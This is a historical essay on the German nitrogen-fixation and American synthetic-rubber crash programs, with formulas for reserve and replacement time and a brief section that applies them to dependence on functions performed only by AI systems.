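# Wartime Crash Programs for Cut-Off Materials, and What They Suggest About Bottlenecks Held by AI

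## Cut-off materials and how to time their replacement

A wartime crash program is a state-backed effort to build a substitute industry much faster than a market would, usually because an enemy has cut off the supply of a raw material. Germany ran one for nitrogen compounds in the First World War, and the United States ran one for rubber in the Second. During the war, each country learned to mass-produce a material it had previously imported from another continent.

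Germany lost its supply of nitrate. In 1913 more than half of the world's nitrogen production came from the deserts of northern Chile as sodium nitrate, or saltpeter. Farmers spread it on their fields, and chemical works used it to make nitric acid, the main ingredient of most explosives. Germany was the largest customer, taking about a third of Chile's exports that year, according to the encyclopedia entry *Nitrate Production in Latin America* on 1914-1918-online. On 8 December 1914, near the Falkland Islands, a British fleet sank the German warships that had been disrupting nitrate shipments, and from 1915 until the end of the war Germany received no Chilean nitrate. 1914-1918-online repeats a common judgment that a munitions shortage would have made Germany lose the war by 1915 if its chemists had been unable to make ammonia from the air and nitric acid from ammonia. Nobody can test that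 claim directly, but it conveys how important the substitute was.

Japanese forces overran Singapore in February 1942 and quickly took almost all of Southeast Asia's rubber-producing regions. By April the United States had lost 97 percent of its natural rubber supply (Field, 2026, *The World War II US Rubber Famine*), and it had effectively no source at home. About 70 percent of its rubber went into tires. That summer President Franklin Roosevelt asked a committee under the financier Bernard Baruch to examine the rubber shortage. The *Report of the Rubber Survey Committee* (Conant, Compton and Baruch, 1942) put the lost share at 90 percent and warned that without immediate action the country would face both military and civilian collapse. The remedy was to make synthetic rubber, mostly from petroleum and grain alcohol.

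### Terms

A *strategic material* is one that war production needs and that comes mostly from sources an enemy can cut off. The term is newer than the German nitrate crisis. Pehrson (1944), in *What Are Strategic and Critical Materials?*, found no sign that American raw-materials experts used "strategic" and "critical" in the later sense during the First World War. The idea was in American law by June 1939, when U.S. Congress (1939) authorized $100 million for stocks of such materials to reduce a "dangerous and costly dependence" on foreign nations. The current American definition, in the U.S. Code's *Title 50—War and National Defense*, covers materials that the country would need in a national emergency and does not find or produce in sufficient quantity, whether or not an enemy could cut off the supply. A country that imports all of some metal from a dozen friendly neighbors runs little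 risk, whereas nitrate and rubber each came overwhelmingly from one distant region by sea.

The *cut-off* is the date from which the usual supply can no longer arrive in useful quantity. This date is often unclear. *Economic Warfare* (Harrison, 2023) describes an Allied blockade of Germany that tightened in steps. It first covered only a narrow list of war goods, widened in March 1915 to everything bound for German ports, and became comprehensive only when the United States joined the war in April 1917. Until then, goods reached Germany through its neutral neighbors. The date for Chilean nitrate is much clearer, around the end of 1914. America's rubber supply was cut off about four months after the attack on Pearl Harbor, because ships already on their way kept arriving, and Field finds that the stockpile peaked in April 1942.

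A *substitute* is another material or process that does the same job, perhaps worse or at higher cost. The two wartime substitutes differed a good deal in quality. Nitric acid from synthetic ammonia is the same chemical as nitric acid from saltpeter, so an explosives maker can use either at the right concentration. Synthetic rubber was a different material from natural rubber, and manufacturers had to blend the two in almost every product. The Baruch committee heard that synthetic rubber also took about a third longer to process.

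*Bridging measures* are the stockpiles, rationing, recycling and minor sources that cover needs until the substitute arrives. Conant and colleagues recommended rationing gasoline nationwide, even though the country had enough, because it was the surest way to stop people wearing out their tires. They also proposed a speed limit of 35 miles an hour, which they expected to make tires last nearly 40 percent longer, and they treated the million tons of rubber already on the nation's vehicles as a reserve. Germany economized too, and Harrison notes that people could often give up many uses of supplies they had thought essential.

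### Where the clock starts and stops

How long it took to replace a cut-off material depends on where the measurement starts and ends. It can start at the first warning, at the cut-off, or at the decision to build. It can end at the first output of the substitute, when essential needs are covered, or at full replacement of the old supply.

In a hypothetical program, officials receive a clear warning 30 months before the cut-off. Six months after the cut-off, the government decides to build plants. The first plant delivers 12 months after the cut-off, supply meets essential needs at 24 months, and the substitute fully replaces the lost material at 48 months.

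| Clock starts at | To first output | To essential needs covered | To full replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| First warning | 42 months | 54 months | 78 months |
| Cut-off | 12 months | 24 months | 48 months |
| Decision to build | 6 months | 18 months | 42 months |

The same program took six months or six and a half years, depending on how it is timed. The bottom row is most useful to an engineer who wants to know how quickly people can build plants, and the top row to a critic of the government. The middle cell matters most for the survival of a country at war. It gives the *replacement time*, which is the time from the cut-off until the substitute and any other remaining supplies together cover essential needs. In the invented case, it is 24 months.

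Even that definition is open to argument, because somebody has to decide what is essential. The Baruch committee's estimate of essential demand included no tires for private cars. If it had, synthetic rubber would have taken longer to cover essential needs. In Germany, the nitrogen problem could be called solved much earlier if only shells counted as essential than if fertilizer did too. Harrison reports that German farm output fell by roughly 40 percent during the war, as mobilization took men, horses, machinery and chemicals from farms.

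Historians of the rubber program also disagree over which stopping point to use. Many accounts describe the program as a near-miracle, and it was very quick if measured by first output or total tonnage. Field objects that the shortage continued after synthetic rubber arrived in quantity. Most products still needed some natural rubber, so the country kept drawing down its stock, which reached its wartime low at the end of 1944. By Field's account, the stock would have run out if the war had continued into 1946. Both descriptions can be true, because synthetic rubber never fully replaced natural rubber during the war.

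### Reserve time

Whether a given replacement time is short enough depends on how long the country can hold out. *Reserve time* is how long stocks and remaining supply can cover essential needs after a cut-off:

**reserve time = stock ÷ (essential use per month − remaining supply per month)**

The bottom of the fraction is the monthly shortfall, which has to come out of the stock. If remaining supply covers essential use, there is no shortfall and the stock lasts indefinitely. Otherwise, the country avoids running out if its replacement time is shorter than its reserve time.

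Suppose a country holds 120,000 tons of some material, needs 20,000 tons a month, and still receives 4,000 tons a month from minor sources. The shortfall is 16,000 tons a month, so the stock lasts seven and a half months. If the substitute will take 18 months, the stock runs out ten and a half months too early. Now suppose rationing halves essential use to 10,000 tons a month. The minor sources still bring in 4,000, so the shortfall drops to 6,000 and the same stock lasts 20 months, about 2.7 times as long. The substitute is then ready two months before the stock runs out.

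Halving use more than doubles the reserve time because the remaining supply stays the same, so the shortfall shrinks by more than half. With no remaining supply, halving use would only double the reserve time in this example, from six months to 12. As the remaining supply approaches half of the original use, the reserve time at half use grows without limit, whereas doubling the stock always just doubles the reserve time. Small imports and strict rationing together therefore make the stock last longer than their separate effects would suggest.

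The formula works fairly well on real figures. Conant and colleagues estimated the stock, imports and essential demand from July 1942 onward. With those estimates, the formula gives about 13 months, which fits their warning that stocks would run out before the end of summer 1943.

The calculation simplifies in two ways. First, factories cannot use the last ton in the warehouse, because they need a certain amount in the pipeline to keep running. The Baruch committee classed more than half of the natural rubber it expected to have left at the end of 1943 as working inventory of this kind. A careful planner subtracts such material from the stock before dividing, which shortens the reserve time. Second, a substitute arrives gradually, and its early output makes the stock last longer. Suppose that in the rationed example above, the substitute takes 24 months to cover the shortfall, but its output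 starts in month 12 and climbs steadily from there. The country draws 72,000 tons from its stock in the first year and 36,000 in the second, 108,000 in all, so it gets through even though its reserve time was only 20 months. If the estimates hold, a country that covers the shortfall within its reserve time will get through, and one that narrowly misses may still be saved by early output.

American stockpile planners use much the same quantities today. The U.S. Code requires the Secretary of Defense to state assumptions about military, industrial and essential civilian needs, foreign supply after shipping losses, domestic production, civilian austerity, and the length of the war. The formula leaves out the war's length, which matters because a stock that outlasts the war makes a substitute unnecessary. Field argues that a much larger prewar rubber stockpile would have cost far less than the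 synthetic program.

*Identifying Risks and Mitigating Disruptions in the Automotive Supply Chain* (Simchi-Levi, Schmidt and colleagues, 2015) applies a similar pair of measures to the carmaker Ford, modeling the effect of a stoppage at any one of its supplier sites. "Time to survive" is the longest that the whole system can run without loss after a site fails, allowing for inventories and alternative suppliers. "Time to recover" is how long the site needs to return to full function. The comparison is the same as for replacing a cut-off material, except that the original source comes back. The researchers calculated survival times partly because they did not trust the recovery times, which suppliers may underestimate. Where survival time is long, an error in the recovery estimate does little harm. Many suppliers had survival times of less than a week, and some of Ford's largest exposures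 were in parts on which it spent relatively little.

Recovery can also take far longer than the stoppage itself. Purdue University's *Predicting the path to supply chain recovery* describes work with the parts maker Denso in which Simchi-Levi found that a 10-day interruption at a semiconductor wafer plant could take six to twelve months to recover from.

### The five stages of replacement

Replacement time has five stages: recognizing the problem, deciding to act, learning the process, building the plants, and raising output. Any stage a country finished before the cut-off doesn't count toward its replacement time, so two countries with equally good engineers can differ widely in how long they take.

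It is hard to date when people recognized that a material might be cut off, because they revise their memories. Conant and colleagues wrote in 1942 that, at the time of Pearl Harbor, few had believed the country would lose 90 percent of its rubber. Field rejects such claims and holds that the loss was widely expected if war with Japan came. The earlier record supports Field's view. Congress had passed its stockpiling law two and a half years before the attack, and Solo (1958), in *Synthetic Rubber*, a study for the U.S. Senate, dates a small program to stockpile natural rubber to the same year as the law.

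A government can see clearly that it may lose a material and still put off replacing it. By November 1940 a plan for an American synthetic rubber industry was moving forward. In February 1941 Jesse Jones, who controlled the government's main lending agencies, cancelled it on the grounds that it would waste public money unless there was an extraordinary emergency. The Baruch committee later blamed the late start partly on procrastination, indecision and conflicts of authority.

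Learning the process means finding out how to make the substitute reliably at industrial scale, and then how to use it. Germany had done much of this for ammonia before the war. The United States had more left to learn about rubber. In February 1942 the Soviet Union, which had been making synthetic rubber for more than ten years, offered to exchange information, but American officials did not take up the offer.

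Each improvement in a process is a reason to redraw the plans, which delays construction. The Baruch committee thought better processes would likely emerge before the program produced much of its planned rubber, but it advised against substituting them for the processes already chosen, arguing that the country could not wait for perfection. Construction also competes with the rest of the war effort for steel, equipment and labor, and the committee feared that a shortage of materials could delay the plants by as much as four months.

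A finished plant may run for months below its rated capacity while its operators find the faults. The problem is worse when several plants form a chain. Synthetic rubber needed one kind of plant to make butadiene, the gas that was its main ingredient, another to make styrene, and a third to combine them. Butadiene was lagging in 1942, so extra capacity in the other two kinds of plant would have added no rubber. The committee estimated that a delay of only 120 days could cut the output expected by the end of 1943 to less than half, because the plants would lose the months in which they were due to produce the most.

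### Bottlenecks held by AI

An *AI-held bottleneck* would be a function that others depend on and that only certain AI systems perform, so that those systems, or whoever controls them, could withdraw it. For example, one company's models might schedule all of a country's freight trains, long after the people who used to do the work had left. If the models stopped, the railways would need to know how long they could run on old timetables (the reserve time) and how long it would take to train staff or install another system (the replacement time). People estimating how long such a bottleneck would last look to nitrate and rubber because both cases have dates and output figures, and both involved large economies with every reason to hurry. Field uses the rubber shortage to ask how much insurance a country should carry when it depends on a foreign supply that others can interrupt, and the same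 question arises for a function that only a few AI systems can perform. Applying the wartime timings to AI would require specifying what counts as a stock of something like train scheduling, what supply would remain after a withdrawal, and which of the five stages were already complete.

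## German nitrogen chemistry before the war, 1898–1914

When Germany lost its Chilean nitrate at the end of 1914, chemists had already found several ways to make nitrogen compounds from air, and companies were selling the products as fertilizer. Much of what had to be learned to replace the nitrate was therefore known before the cut-off. The main technical gap was in the last factory step, turning ammonia into nitric acid for explosives.

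Nitrogen gas makes up about four-fifths of the atmosphere, but most plants cannot use it because its atoms are tightly bound in pairs. *Fixed nitrogen* is nitrogen in a compound such as ammonia or nitrate, which crops and explosives makers can use. According to *The Synthetic Nitrogen Industry in World War I* (Travis, 2015), researchers had reportedly produced 3,000 publications and patents on fixing nitrogen from the air by 1914. Most did not lead to a commercial process.

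### Why explosives depended on Chile

The main high explosives of 1914 were nitro compounds. To make one, a chemical works treats an organic compound with a mixture of nitric and sulfuric acids. The nitric acid replaces some of the compound's hydrogen atoms with nitro groups, each made of one nitrogen and two oxygen atoms. Toluene, a liquid from coal tar, becomes trinitrotoluene, or TNT:

**C₇H₈ + 3HNO₃ → C₇H₅N₃O₆ + 3H₂O**

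The nitro groups put oxygen inside the molecule, so the explosive needs no air to go off. Phenol, another coal-tar product, gives picric acid in the same way. German dye companies had decades of experience with these reactions, because many dyes start from similar nitro compounds. They had the equipment and the coal tar, but the nitric acid came from imported saltpeter, which factories heated with sulfuric acid in cast-iron pots:

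**NaNO₃ + H₂SO₄ → HNO₃ + NaHSO₄**

By these equations, a ton of TNT takes at least 1.1 tons of pure sodium nitrate, even if the factory wastes nothing.

Explosives were nevertheless a minor use of nitrate in peacetime. 1914-1918-online puts their share of Chile's exports before the war at about a fifth.

### Crookes and Ostwald

In 1898, the British chemist Sir William Crookes gave the best-known warning about nitrate in his presidential address to the British Association for the Advancement of Science. He predicted that once Chile's deposits ran out, a fertilizer crisis would cause a wheat shortage unless chemists learned to fix nitrogen from the air. Some contemporaries thought he exaggerated. Estimates of how long the deposits would last ranged from 20 years to more than a century, with the nitrate industry's own figures at the long end. The pessimists were wrong about the date, as Chile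 exported almost 3 million tons in 1916, more than before the war.

In a newspaper article in the summer of 1903, the German chemist Wilhelm Ostwald warned that war could cut off a country's nitrate supply, however much was left in the ground. "Without saltpetre the best military is almost helpless," he wrote, as quoted in Travis (2015), *Nitrogen, Novel High-Pressure Chemistry, and the German War Effort (1900-1918)*. If two great powers went to war and one could stop exports from Chile's few harbors, he argued, the other would be almost unable to fight. Ostwald had a commercial interest, since he had applied the year before for a patent on making nitric acid from ammonia, but his forecast was still close to what the British navy did 11 years later.

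Companies took up nitrogen chemistry mainly to sell fertilizer. They feared that Chile's nitrate deposits would run out, and they disliked paying the cartels that controlled the supply. German officers gave little thought to the nitrogen supply before 1914, so Germany's prewar head start was largely a by-product of a peacetime market.

### Germany's nitrogen in 1913

Travis reproduces figures for Germany's 1913 nitrogen consumption that a German newspaper published after the war. The tonnages below include only the nitrogen in each product.

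| Source | Nitrogen (tons) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Chilean nitrate | 116,000 | 52.1% |
| Ammonia from gasworks | 92,000 | 41.3% |
| Cyanamide | 6,000 | 2.7% |
| Norwegian nitrate (electric arc) | 4,500 | 2.0% |
| Haber-Bosch ammonia | 4,000 | 1.8% |
| Total | 222,500 | 100% |

Together, the processes that took nitrogen from the air supplied 14,500 tons, or 6.5 percent. Gasworks were the only large domestic source. When a plant heats coal to make gas or coke, some of the coal's nitrogen comes off as ammonia, which the plant can wash out and sell as ammonium sulfate. But the ammonia was a by-product, so output depended on how much coal the plants processed. To replace the Chilean half of its supply, Germany would have to enlarge one or more of the three small industries at the bottom of the table.

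### The electric arc

The oldest of the three routes imitates lightning. At very high temperatures, nitrogen and oxygen combine to form nitric oxide, which takes up more oxygen as it cools and then reacts with water to make nitric acid:

**N₂ + O₂ ⇌ 2NO**

**2NO + O₂ → 2NO₂**

**3NO₂ + H₂O → 2HNO₃ + NO**

A furnace that makes nitric oxide has to heat a large volume of air and then chill it fast, because nitric oxide breaks down if it cools slowly. The Norwegian physicist Kristian Birkeland found a way to heat the air in February 1903. When an electromagnetic cannon he was demonstrating short-circuited, he noticed that the magnetic field bent the flames at the muzzle. About a week later he met the engineer Samuel Eyde at a dinner party, and they applied for a patent before the end of the month. Their furnace used a magnet to spread an electric arc into a broad disc of flame, and they blew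 air through it.

The gas leaving the furnace contained only 2 to 3 percent nitric oxide. It passed through cooling vessels and then up a series of stone towers, where water trickling over broken quartz absorbed it. The first tower produced acid of about 50 percent strength. Norsk Hydro, the company that Birkeland and Eyde founded, mostly combined the acid with limestone and sold the resulting calcium nitrate as "Norwegian saltpeter."

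The arc process was the only one of the three routes that produced nitric acid directly, but it used a great deal of electricity. BASF, Germany's leading dye maker, developed its own arc furnace, which Travis reports used nearly 67,000 kilowatt-hours per ton of nitrogen. Replacing Germany's 116,000 tons of Chilean nitrogen this way would have taken almost 890 megawatts of continuous power. The hydroelectric station that Norsk Hydro completed at Rjukan in 1911, then the largest in the world, generated 140,000 horsepower, or about 104 megawatts. Germany would have needed eight or nine such stations, and it lacked Norway's waterfalls. BASF sold its share of the Norwegian venture in 1911.

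### Cyanamide

The *cyanamide process* fixes nitrogen by heating calcium carbide in nitrogen gas. It starts from lime and coke, which an electric furnace turns into carbide. The carbide absorbs nitrogen and becomes calcium cyanamide, and steam then breaks the cyanamide down to release ammonia:

**CaO + 3C → CaC₂ + CO**

**CaC₂ + N₂ → CaCN₂ + C**

**CaCN₂ + 3H₂O → CaCO₃ + 2NH₃**

The German chemists Adolph Frank and Nikodem Caro came across the second reaction in the 1890s while looking for a cheap way to make cyanide, which gold mines used to extract the metal from ore. In 1901 Frank's son Albert and a colleague found that cyanamide also released ammonia in damp soil, so farmers could spread it directly as fertilizer.

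The first factories failed because they heated the carbide from outside, which quickly wore out the vessels. Adolph Frank saw that the carbide gave off heat as it absorbed nitrogen. He put a thin carbon rod in the middle of the charge, used current to start the reaction there, and let it spread outward. The current ran for about 25 hours and the furnace stood for another ten. A rival inventor, Ferdinand Polzenius, found that adding calcium chloride lowered the working temperature from about 1,100 °C to between 700 and 800 °C. The two groups reached an agreement over his patent in 1908, and German production then grew.

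By 1912 three German factories could make a total of about 35,500 tons of cyanamide a year. That contained about 7,100 tons of nitrogen, if nitrogen made up a fifth of the weight, as in the 1913 figures. At Knapsack, near Cologne, men used six-meter rods to tap carbide from furnaces at over 2,000 °C, and few could stand the work for long. Making cyanamide also took a lot of electricity, as well as pure nitrogen, which the factories got by liquefying air. But the process didn't require high pressures, and by 1914 cyanamide makers had several years of experience running full-size plants.

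### Making ammonia from its elements

The third route, the *Haber-Bosch process*, makes ammonia from nitrogen and hydrogen at high pressure over a catalyst, a substance that speeds up a reaction without being used up itself. The equation is simple:

**N₂ + 3H₂ ⇌ 2NH₃ (releasing 92 kilojoules)**

The double arrow means that the reaction runs both ways, and the mixture settles at an equilibrium where ammonia forms and breaks down at the same rate. Because forming ammonia releases heat, a higher temperature shifts that equilibrium back toward nitrogen and hydrogen. A cool reactor would therefore eventually give a good yield, but the gases hardly react at low temperatures. A hot reactor reaches equilibrium quickly, but the mixture then contains almost no ammonia. In 1904 and 1905 the chemist Fritz Haber, working at Karlsruhe, measured a yield of about 0.005 percent at 1,000 °C and ordinary pressure.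 He concluded that the process would need a catalyst that worked at around 300 °C, and he dropped the subject because he knew of none.

He returned to it because a rival, Walther Nernst, disputed his measurements. Nernst had run the reaction under pressure, and Haber repeated his own work that way to defend it. Four volumes of nitrogen and hydrogen make only two of ammonia, so compressing the mixture favors ammonia. The effect is large. For a mixture of three parts hydrogen to one part nitrogen, the fraction of ammonia at equilibrium, *x*, follows from the pressure *P* in atmospheres and a constant *K* that depends only on the temperature (treating the gases as ideal):

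**x ÷ (1 − x)² = 0.325 × √K × P**

As long as *x* is small, the left side is almost equal to *x*, so doubling the pressure nearly doubles the share of ammonia. Haber calculated that at 600 °C and 200 atmospheres the gas would contain about 8 percent ammonia. From that figure, the formula gives about 0.05 percent at the same temperature and ordinary pressure, so the higher pressure increases the yield about 170-fold.

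A good catalyst lets the gases react fast enough at 500 or 600 °C, where the equilibrium favors ammonia far more than at 1,000 °C, though it does not change the equilibrium itself. In March 1909 Haber and his English assistant, Robert Le Rossignol, found that finely divided osmium, a rare metal, worked best. In an American patent, they claimed the use of osmium as the catalyst at pressures above 100 atmospheres.

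Even then, most of the gas passed through unchanged, so Haber and Le Rossignol recycled it. They cooled the mixture under pressure until the ammonia liquefied, drained it off, and pumped the remaining nitrogen and hydrogen back over the catalyst. If a twentieth of the gas reacts on each pass, 40 percent has reacted after ten passes and 90 percent after 45. The hot gas leaving the reactor warmed the cold gas going in, which saved fuel. Haber's Nobel *Award ceremony speech* notes that nobody had previously tried to circulate gas at such pressures near red heat.

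### From Karlsruhe to Oppau

BASF had been paying for Haber's research since 1908, though its research director still preferred the electric arc for fixing nitrogen. On 1 July 1909 the company sent its nitrogen specialist, Carl Bosch, to Karlsruhe with the chemist Alwin Mittasch and a mechanic to see Haber's apparatus. A bolt gave way under the pressure, and Bosch went home before Haber's team could repair it. The other two stayed and saw the apparatus produce liquid ammonia the next day. Haber reported to the company that it had run for about five hours and steadily produced two cubic centimeters a minute. At that rate it would have made a little under two kilograms a day, about one ten-thousandth of the initial output of the factory BASF opened four years later.

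In his Nobel lecture, *The development of the chemical high pressure method* (1932), Bosch listed three things his team needed before it could build a plant: cheap gases, a durable catalyst, and apparatus that could withstand the conditions. The team worked on all three at the same time.

Osmium worked as a catalyst but was too scarce to use, with a world supply that Bosch estimated at a few kilograms. Uranium also worked, but traces of oxygen and water ruined it. Mittasch's group built about two dozen small test reactors and tried thousands of samples. By 1910 they were getting good results with iron containing small amounts of other substances, called promoters. Published test counts range from 2,000 to 20,000, mainly because they stop at different dates. Travis counts more than 6,500 tests of 2,500 mixtures in the search that found the catalyst, and about 20,000 tests by the time the studies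 ended in 1922.

The apparatus nearly stopped the project. In 1910 Bosch's team ran two steel reactor tubes in a reinforced concrete chamber, well away from other people. Each burst after 80 hours. Bosch at first suspected nitrogen, but chemical analysis found none in the damaged metal. He had trained as a metallurgist, and he examined the steel under a microscope. Hydrogen had soaked into the hot wall and reacted with the carbon that gives steel its strength:

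**Fe₃C + 2H₂ → 3Fe + CH₄**

The trapped methane cracked the metal. Lower temperatures only delayed the damage, since the catalyst needed at least 400 °C. The other metals the team tested either failed or let hydrogen through.

In early 1911 Bosch solved the problem by replacing the single wall with two. A thin inner lining of soft, low-carbon iron kept the gas in, and a thick outer jacket of ordinary steel held the pressure. Hydrogen still seeped through the lining, but grooves on the lining's outer surface led the gas to small holes in the jacket, where it escaped before it could build up enough pressure to attack the steel. The lining turned brittle in time, but this did no harm because the jacket pressed against it on all sides, leaving it no room to stretch and crack.

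This removed the main obstacle, but breakdowns continued. Heating the reactors from outside weakened the jackets until they buckled, and there was a series of heavy explosions. The engineers then heated the reactors from inside by letting in a little air and burning some of the hydrogen. They also had trouble with the compressors, the first of which ran for no more than half a day at a time. Existing compressors were used for air in mines and liquefaction plants, where a leak or a short stop did not matter. With hydrogen, a leak could start a fire, and any stoppage upset the whole plant for hours.

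The remaining problem was hydrogen, which Bosch described as the largest item in the cost of ammonia. BASF made it by passing steam over glowing coke, and later used a second reaction with steam to get more hydrogen from the carbon monoxide:

**C + H₂O → CO + H₂**

**CO + H₂O → CO₂ + H₂**

The plant's *feedstocks* (raw materials) were coke, water and air, and Germany had plenty of all three. The gas made from them still needed thorough cleaning, because carbon monoxide and sulfur poison the iron catalyst.

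After successful tests in March 1911 with a reactor four meters high, BASF ordered a full-size plant. Its workers began installing the equipment at Oppau, just north of the main factory at Ludwigshafen, in September 1912. The plant started production on 9 September 1913 and turned its ammonia into ammonium sulfate for farmers. The project took a little over four years from Haber's demonstration, with about 20 months spent making the process work and another 30 months between the March 1911 tests and the first output. Oppau had been running for 15 months by the time of the cut-off.

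Accounts of Oppau's initial output give either 20 or 30 tons of ammonia a day. Travis reports that output began at 20 tons and soon rose to 30. In his longer history, he puts it at about 30 in the summer of 1914, mostly on the basis of postwar figures. He also cites an estimate for 1913 of 600 tons a month, or 20 a day. According to the same estimate, that ammonia made 3,000 tons of ammonium sulfate a month, but that much sulfate would have required about 770 tons of ammonia, or 26 a day. The simplest reading is that the plant started at about 20 tons a day and reached about 30 before the war, and that some writers give the later rate as the initial one.

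These rates also cast doubt on the figure of 4,000 tons of nitrogen in the last line of the 1913 table. Oppau ran for only 114 days that year. At 20 to 30 tons of ammonia a day, it would have produced between 1,900 and 2,800 tons of nitrogen. The newspaper may have used a twelve-month period that ran into 1914. Either way, Haber-Bosch ammonia supplied less than 2 percent of Germany's nitrogen in the last full year of peace.

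### From ammonia to nitric acid

Cyanamide and Haber-Bosch plants both delivered ammonia, which farmers could use and explosives makers could not. To make nitric acid, a factory mixes ammonia with air and passes it over a hot catalyst:

**4NH₃ + 5O₂ → 4NO + 6H₂O**

From there the steps are the same as in the arc process: the nitric oxide takes up more oxygen, and water absorbs the result. The difficulty is that ammonia can also burn in another way:

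**4NH₃ + 3O₂ → 2N₂ + 6H₂O**

This second reaction turns the fixed nitrogen back into nitrogen gas, so the catalyst has to favor the first. In his 1905 book on gas reactions, Haber wrote that making nitric acid from ammonia always seemed to lose an appreciable amount of nitrogen this way, and he thought the arc process was the better prospect.

Ostwald and his assistant Eberhard Brauer worked out a method for making nitric acid from ammonia with a platinum catalyst in 1900 and 1901. A coal company built the first large plant at Gerthe, in the Ruhr, in 1908, using ammonia from its coke ovens. In 1911 the plant made 1,495 tons of nitric acid. Its platinum strips lasted only four to six weeks, and the acid corroded the absorption equipment. The German patent office rejected Ostwald's main application because others had already published the idea, which left competitors free to work on it. One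 of them, Karl Kaiser, proposed a fine platinum gauze in 1911, and a pilot plant went up in Berlin around 1912. Its only customer before the war was in Kharkov, then part of the Russian Empire.

Companies had little reason to build large ammonia oxidation plants while imports of Chilean nitrate continued, because nitrate was a cheaper source of nitric acid. Travis concludes that nobody ran these processes on a large scale before August 1914. Platinum was another weakness, since it came from the Ural Mountains in Russia, soon to be an enemy. Caro's company planned to use thorium oxide instead at its cyanamide works in Bavaria. At BASF, Mittasch and a colleague found a promising iron-based catalyst in July 1914, the month before Germany went to war.

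### What was ready in August 1914

| Step | State in August 1914 | Scale reached |
|---|---|---|
| Nitric acid by electric arc | Proven, mostly in Norway | 4,500 tons of nitrogen to Germany in 1913 |
| Cyanamide | Proven in several German factories | About 7,100 tons of nitrogen a year |
| Haber-Bosch ammonia | Proven in one plant, not yet a year old | About 9,000 tons of nitrogen a year |
| Ammonia to nitric acid over platinum | Small works and pilot plants | About 330 tons of nitrogen at Gerthe in 1911 |
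| Ammonia to nitric acid over iron | Laboratory discovery | None |

Germany did not have enough capacity to replace the nitrogen it imported from Chile. Even at 30 tons of ammonia a day, the Oppau plant could replace only about 8 percent of it, so replacing all of it would have taken about 13 plants of that size. But BASF had a working plant to copy, whereas the United States in 1941 would have none for most of its synthetic rubber program.

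For explosives alone, Germany had the ammonia but lacked the means to turn it into nitric acid. If Germany used Chilean nitrate in the same proportions as the rest of the world, about 23,000 tons of the nitrogen in it went into explosives in 1913. German gasworks already produced four times that much nitrogen as ammonia, and in an emergency the government could take some of it from farmers. But Gerthe's output in 1911 was less than 2 percent of what explosives required in peacetime, and no German company had yet built an oxidation plant big enough to supply an army.

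## Nitrogen under blockade, 1914–1918

The German army went to war in August 1914 expecting to defeat France within weeks, so it had no plan for replacing Chilean nitrate. French and British troops stopped its advance at the Marne in early September, and both sides dug in. Over the next four years, German companies, with heavy support from the state, built the nitric acid works and ammonia plants that the country had lacked. They kept the army supplied with explosives, but farms got much less nitrogen than in peacetime.

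### From the Marne to the Falklands

On 13 August 1914 the Prussian war minister put Walther Rathenau, of the electrical company AEG, in charge of a new War Raw Materials Office. Even the chemical industry did not yet see nitrogen as urgent. Travis reports that in late August Bosch told Haber, who was working with Rathenau, that he expected no significant expansion at Oppau soon beyond what BASF had planned before the war.

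Trench warfare soon changed that. The army calculated that it needed at least 12,000 tons of explosives a month, 20 times peacetime production, and explosives makers required 20,000 tons of sodium nitrate for November alone. The chemist Emil Fischer reviewed the nitrogen supply for Rathenau's office and, in a report of 1 October, recommended making ammonia on a large scale by the Haber-Bosch process and converting it into nitric acid, although the conversion method was far from perfect. Rathenau then arranged for Bosch to meet War Ministry officials in Berlin. Bosch was struck by how little senior officers knew, and had to explain to them why explosives depended on Chilean nitrate.

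That month Bosch promised that an enlarged Oppau would meet much of the army's need by the following spring. He could promise this because Mittasch and a colleague had found an iron-based catalyst in July, which freed BASF from using Russian platinum. Haber, who was not a neutral negotiator because he earned royalties on BASF's ammonia, drafted a contract for the government on 24 October. The two sides reopened it in November and had it ready to sign in mid-January 1915, with the subsidy raised from four million marks to six million. Fischer urged Bosch to start enlarging the plant without waiting for the contract.

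The Falklands battle of 8 December came in the middle of these talks. Five weeks earlier, a German squadron had beaten a British one off the Chilean port of Coronel, and it had briefly seemed possible that the navy could help nitrate reach Germany. Fischer's report came ten weeks before the cut-off, so by the time the nitrate stopped, Germany had already recognized the problem and was deciding what to build.

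### Acid strong enough for explosives

BASF began making nitric acid from ammonia in May 1915, about seven months after Bosch's promise, five months after the Falklands battle and four months after the contract was ready. This was slightly later than the March or April date Bosch had spoken of, according to Travis's 2015 lecture paper.

Explosives makers needed concentrated nitric acid. Absorbing nitrogen oxides in water produces dilute acid, which distillation cannot bring above 68.5 percent because at that strength the acid and water boil off together in a fixed proportion. Making nitroglycerin, an ingredient of many propellants, requires acid of 98 or 99 percent.

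At first the companies got around this wastefully, by turning the dilute acid into artificial saltpeter and back into acid. They neutralized it with soda, dried the product to sodium nitrate, and treated that with sulfuric acid, as they had always done with Chilean nitrate. Around May 1915 they began to replace this process with a tower packed with rings. A mixture of nitric and concentrated sulfuric acid ran down the tower while steam rose from the bottom. The sulfuric acid held back the water, and concentrated nitric acid left the top as vapor.

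Bosch agreed to share BASF's catalyst results with other firms, and the dye maker Bayer was running a similar process in 1915. In November and December 1914 a third dye company, Hoechst, bought almost half the shares in the company that ran the Knapsack cyanamide works, which gave Hoechst priority access to the cyanamide as a source of ammonia. By the spring of 1915 Hoechst was making nitric acid with a platinum catalyst.

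In 1918 Hoechst made the equivalent of 375 tons of pure nitric acid a day, compared with BASF's 140. Some of the ammonia Hoechst used came from BASF, so these figures understate how much the Haber-Bosch process contributed. The Hoechst plant was expensive to run, and the company shut much of it down after the war.

### What covered the gap

Between the cut-off and the first acid from Oppau, Germany relied partly on stocks. Its army had captured more than 20,000 tons of saltpeter the Belgians left at Antwerp, and German companies held some too. In late 1914 Haber estimated the stocks at about 14,000 tons. If that figure excluded the Antwerp saltpeter, the country had about 34,000 tons, enough for seven weeks at November's rate of 20,000 tons a month. If it included whatever remained from Antwerp, the stocks would have lasted three weeks. Either way, the stocks alone would have lasted much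 less than the five months that passed before Oppau delivered.

Several smaller supplies helped to fill the difference:

- Norsk Hydro sold its arc-process nitrate to both sides. Germany received about 13 percent of its output, and perhaps less after its contracts ended in 1915.
- Coke ovens and gasworks went on producing ammonia. The owners of the Gerthe acid works told Fischer they could build 20 plants to turn it into 6,000 tons of sodium nitrate a month, or 30 percent of November's requirement.
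- The cyanamide works at Trostberg, in Bavaria, already had equipment for turning its ammonia into nitric acid.
- BASF stopped making fertilizer at Oppau in late 1914 and sent the ammonia to munitions makers.

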